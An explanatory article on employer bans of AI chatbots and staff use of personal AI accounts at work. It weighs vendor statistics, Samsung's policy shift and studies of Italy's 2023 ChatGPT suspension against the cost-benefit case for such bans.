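Samsung built its own AI platform, Gauss, and encouraged staff to use it. In June 2026, its consumer devices division also allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that the chip division had not yet set a date to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced company accounts for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and for the devices division worldwide.

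Samsung said it wanted to let employees choose the tools that best suited their work, which suggests that Gauss alone wasn't enough. Neither announcement gives the number of employees who used outside chatbots during the restrictions, so it's unclear how well the ban worked.

### How many people use personal accounts at work

The best figures on shadow AI come from companies that monitor network or browser traffic, because they record what people did. Surveys rely on employees to admit to breaking rules and to know which tools their employer has approved. But the monitoring companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when employers worry about shadow AI, and they don't all count the same thing.

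Netskope, which sells software for controlling companies' internet traffic, found that 47% of the people who used generative AI at work in 2025 used personal AI apps. In mid-2026, it reported that the share was 44%, with 30% using only personal apps and 14% using both personal and company ones.

An annual study of data breaches by Verizon, which sells network and security services, found that 67% of users reach AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices, according to the National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes this figure to browser data from Keep Aware, a security company.

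Verizon's 45% figure measures employees' AI use in general, not just their use of unapproved tools. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says in its opening summary that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. But the same announcement later describes the 45% as employees who frequently use AI tools, and the study itself counts regular users "authorized or not".

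Akamai's data come from LayerX, a browser security company it recently bought. They show that 47% of AI conversations at work took place under personal identities. This matches Netskope's 2025 figure only by coincidence, because Netskope's figure is a share of people, not conversations. For example, if five employees each have one conversation on a personal account and five others each have nine on a company account, half the employees use personal accounts, but only 10% of the conversations are on those accounts.

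| Source | What it counts | Share on personal accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netskope, 2025 | People who use AI at work | 47% |
| Netskope, mid-2026 | People who use AI at work | 44% |
| Verizon, 2025 data | People who use AI on company devices | 67% |
| Akamai, 2026 | AI conversations at work | 47% |

Averaging these numbers would mix people with conversations, and the companies have different customers. Even Netskope's two figures may not be comparable. In its first report, 15% of staff used AI apps each month in 2025, while in its second, 34% used them each week in mid-2025, so the definitions must have changed.

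None of the figures measures how many people broke a rule, because some employers allow personal accounts. The figures also miss most of what employees do on their own phones, so a ban that moved all chatbot use from work laptops to phones would look like a complete success in the data.

### Whether bans cause shadow AI

These figures are good evidence that many people use personal accounts at work. But the share of employees who use AI doesn't show what they would do with or without a ban, so the figures can't establish that bans cause this use or that it does more harm than the bans prevent. Both claims often accompany the figures. For example, Kiteworks, which sells data security software, cites Verizon's 45% in a passage arguing that the data don't support a ban.

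The history suggests that bans aren't the main reason people use personal AI accounts at work. Netskope says that in 2023, before employers began to supply approved tools, nearly all the AI traffic it saw at work came from personal use. People used their own accounts because they had no others. The 14% who now use both kinds of account show that some people keep a personal one even when they have an alternative.

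A ban could still push some people from company accounts to personal ones. To measure this, researchers would have to compare firms before and after a ban with similar firms that didn't introduce one. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison.

Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps, and argues that blocking works. Over a year in which the number of AI apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600, the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. This is weak evidence, because someone who already has ChatGPT has little reason to try hundreds of other apps, blocked or not. The evidence also concerns blocks on particular apps, such as DeepSeek, which 43% of organisations block. Employees who can't open DeepSeek can often use an approved chatbot instead, which makes the block much easier to accept than a ban on all AI.

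### What happens when employers supply a tool

In the year to October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The number of people with personal accounts still rose, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. An organisation that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have ended with 300, of whom 141 used personal accounts, an increase of about 80%.

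Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* summarises Netskope's European data, which allow a similar calculation. The share of staff who used AI rose from 35% to 65% in a year. Among those users, the share using personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, and the share using company accounts rose from 28% to 72%.

| Out of every 100 employees | A year earlier | 2026 |
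| --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI | 35 | 65 |
| Used a personal account | 28 | 28 |
| Used a company account | 10 | 47 |

About as many people used personal accounts at the end as at the beginning. Approved tools may still have helped, because if 79% of the larger group had used personal accounts, there would have been 51 such users instead of 28. But the published figures don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether the original users switched and newcomers took their place. They also lack a comparison group of employers that didn't supply a tool. An employer could provide better evidence by giving company accounts to randomly chosen departments first, then comparing personal account use in those departments with use in the rest.

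The global shift away from personal accounts stopped around March 2026 and has since reversed slightly. A growing number of people use both personal and company accounts, which Netskope takes as a sign that company tools still lack convenience or features they want.

Approved tools can also show staff information they aren't allowed to see when an employer connects the tools to internal databases. Netskope counted 31 such violations a week in the average organisation in mid-2026, up from 12 a year earlier. Violations in which someone sent out data were more common, at 69 a week.

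### Whether bans do more harm than they prevent

The third claim has the weakest evidence. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* describes a study of 602 breaches and names shadow AI as one reason average costs reached a record. But the study covers only organisations that had a breach, so it can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weaker security in other ways. Even if shadow AI does raise costs, that could support a ban as easily as it could count against one.

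By the earlier formula, a ban that stops 70% of risky use and moves the other 30% to personal phones lowers total harm unless each remaining use becomes more than 3.3 times as harmful. Whether that is plausible depends on what staff used before. If they already used personal accounts, the employer had no contract with the provider covering that use, and the main change is that its network can no longer detect it. If the employer withdraws company accounts, staff who keep using AI lose much more protection.

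### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

National bans are easier to study than company bans. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT that took effect the next day. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The ban ended about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

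Because the ban was sudden and affected only Italy, researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries. The comparison used public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Within weeks of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, the versions of a program that a developer publishes for others to use. About 2.4% of developers with a listed employer or other organisation published a release on a given day, and the ban reduced this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Over the next three working days, the effect on releases was close to zero. Broader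 measures of output didn't change significantly, and developers without a listed organisation showed no clear effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of circumvention. On Google Trends' relative scale of 0 to 100, searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher than expected on the first working day of the ban and averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. The number of people using Tor through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9.4%, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers lost time looking for a way around the ban and then got back to work. That would explain the quick recovery, but they had no daily data on VPN use and couldn't see who got back into ChatGPT.

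Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 developers to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The main results no longer include the 50% fall. Overall, developers were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day, but their chance of closing an issue (such as a bug report) fell by about a third.

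Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The rise in accepted changes remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the rise in activity mostly didn't. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these developers faulty code or distracting them.

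A later analysis, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It covered 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Output, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge code, fell by 6.4% during the ban (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 10%) and returned to normal afterwards. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, with no significant change among more experienced developers.

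| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Bonabi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Time studied during the ban | Five working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Overall effect | Releases down about 50% for two days, in one group | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | No separate estimate by experience in the main result | About 10% more likely to be active for two days | Output down 15.2% |

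Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study was too short to capture the effect, but this can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate for the first week alone is a fall of 7.9%. The studies also defined inexperience differently and used different comparison countries. One measured output by whether a developer did anything on a given day, and the other by how much they did.

Output didn't recover steadily during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced output by 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% in its four successive weeks, though the middle two estimates are indistinguishable from zero. If developers had gradually restored their access with VPNs, the effect should have stayed small in the fourth week.

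Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs distorted their results by looking at the first week separately, assuming that few people had a VPN by then. That assumption is doubtful because VPN searches peaked on the first working day. Any VPN use would make the measured fall smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. They also found no sign that developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover.

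The longer study is better evidence of how the ban affected programmers, and a modest loss is more likely than a 50% fall. None of the studies measured the ban's effect on privacy. The ban may have pressured OpenAI to address the regulator's concerns, which would have helped even people who used a VPN throughout.

### The case for a ban

For some employers, a single leak could do more damage than years of lost productivity. If a company bans AI for 1,000 developers who each cost $100,000 a year, and their output falls by 6.4%, as in Italy, the ban costs about $6.4 million a year. If the company has a trade secret worth $1 billion, the ban breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the secret by 0.64 percentage points.

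The ban doesn't have to be fully effective to do that. If staff use of chatbots creates a 2% chance of losing the secret each year, a ban that halves the risk saves $10 million a year on average. The company would gain overall even though many people ignored the rule, so continued use doesn't prove that the ban failed.

But a ban probably costs more now than it did in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and programmers mostly copied code in and out of it. By mid-2026, 75% of the organisations Netskope monitors used Claude Code, up from less than 1% a year earlier. If a ban now reduced output by 20%, it would cost the same company $20 million a year and would have to lower the risk by two percentage points.

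A ban also has to be better than the alternatives. A company account with suitable terms might remove most of the risk and keep most of the output. That wasn't a realistic option for Samsung in May 2023, so a temporary ban made more sense then than it would today. A ban covering only chip designs or patient records, for example, would use up less of employees' compliance budget than a ban on every AI tool for every task.

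Some data may be too sensitive to send to any outside provider, regardless of the contract terms. For this data, employers can offer staff an open-weight model that runs on the company's own machines. In Netskope's data, 41% of organisations already use Ollama, a program for running such models. These models are weaker than the best hosted ones, so some staff will still be tempted to use a personal account, but the employer can forbid outside tools without asking staff to give up AI.
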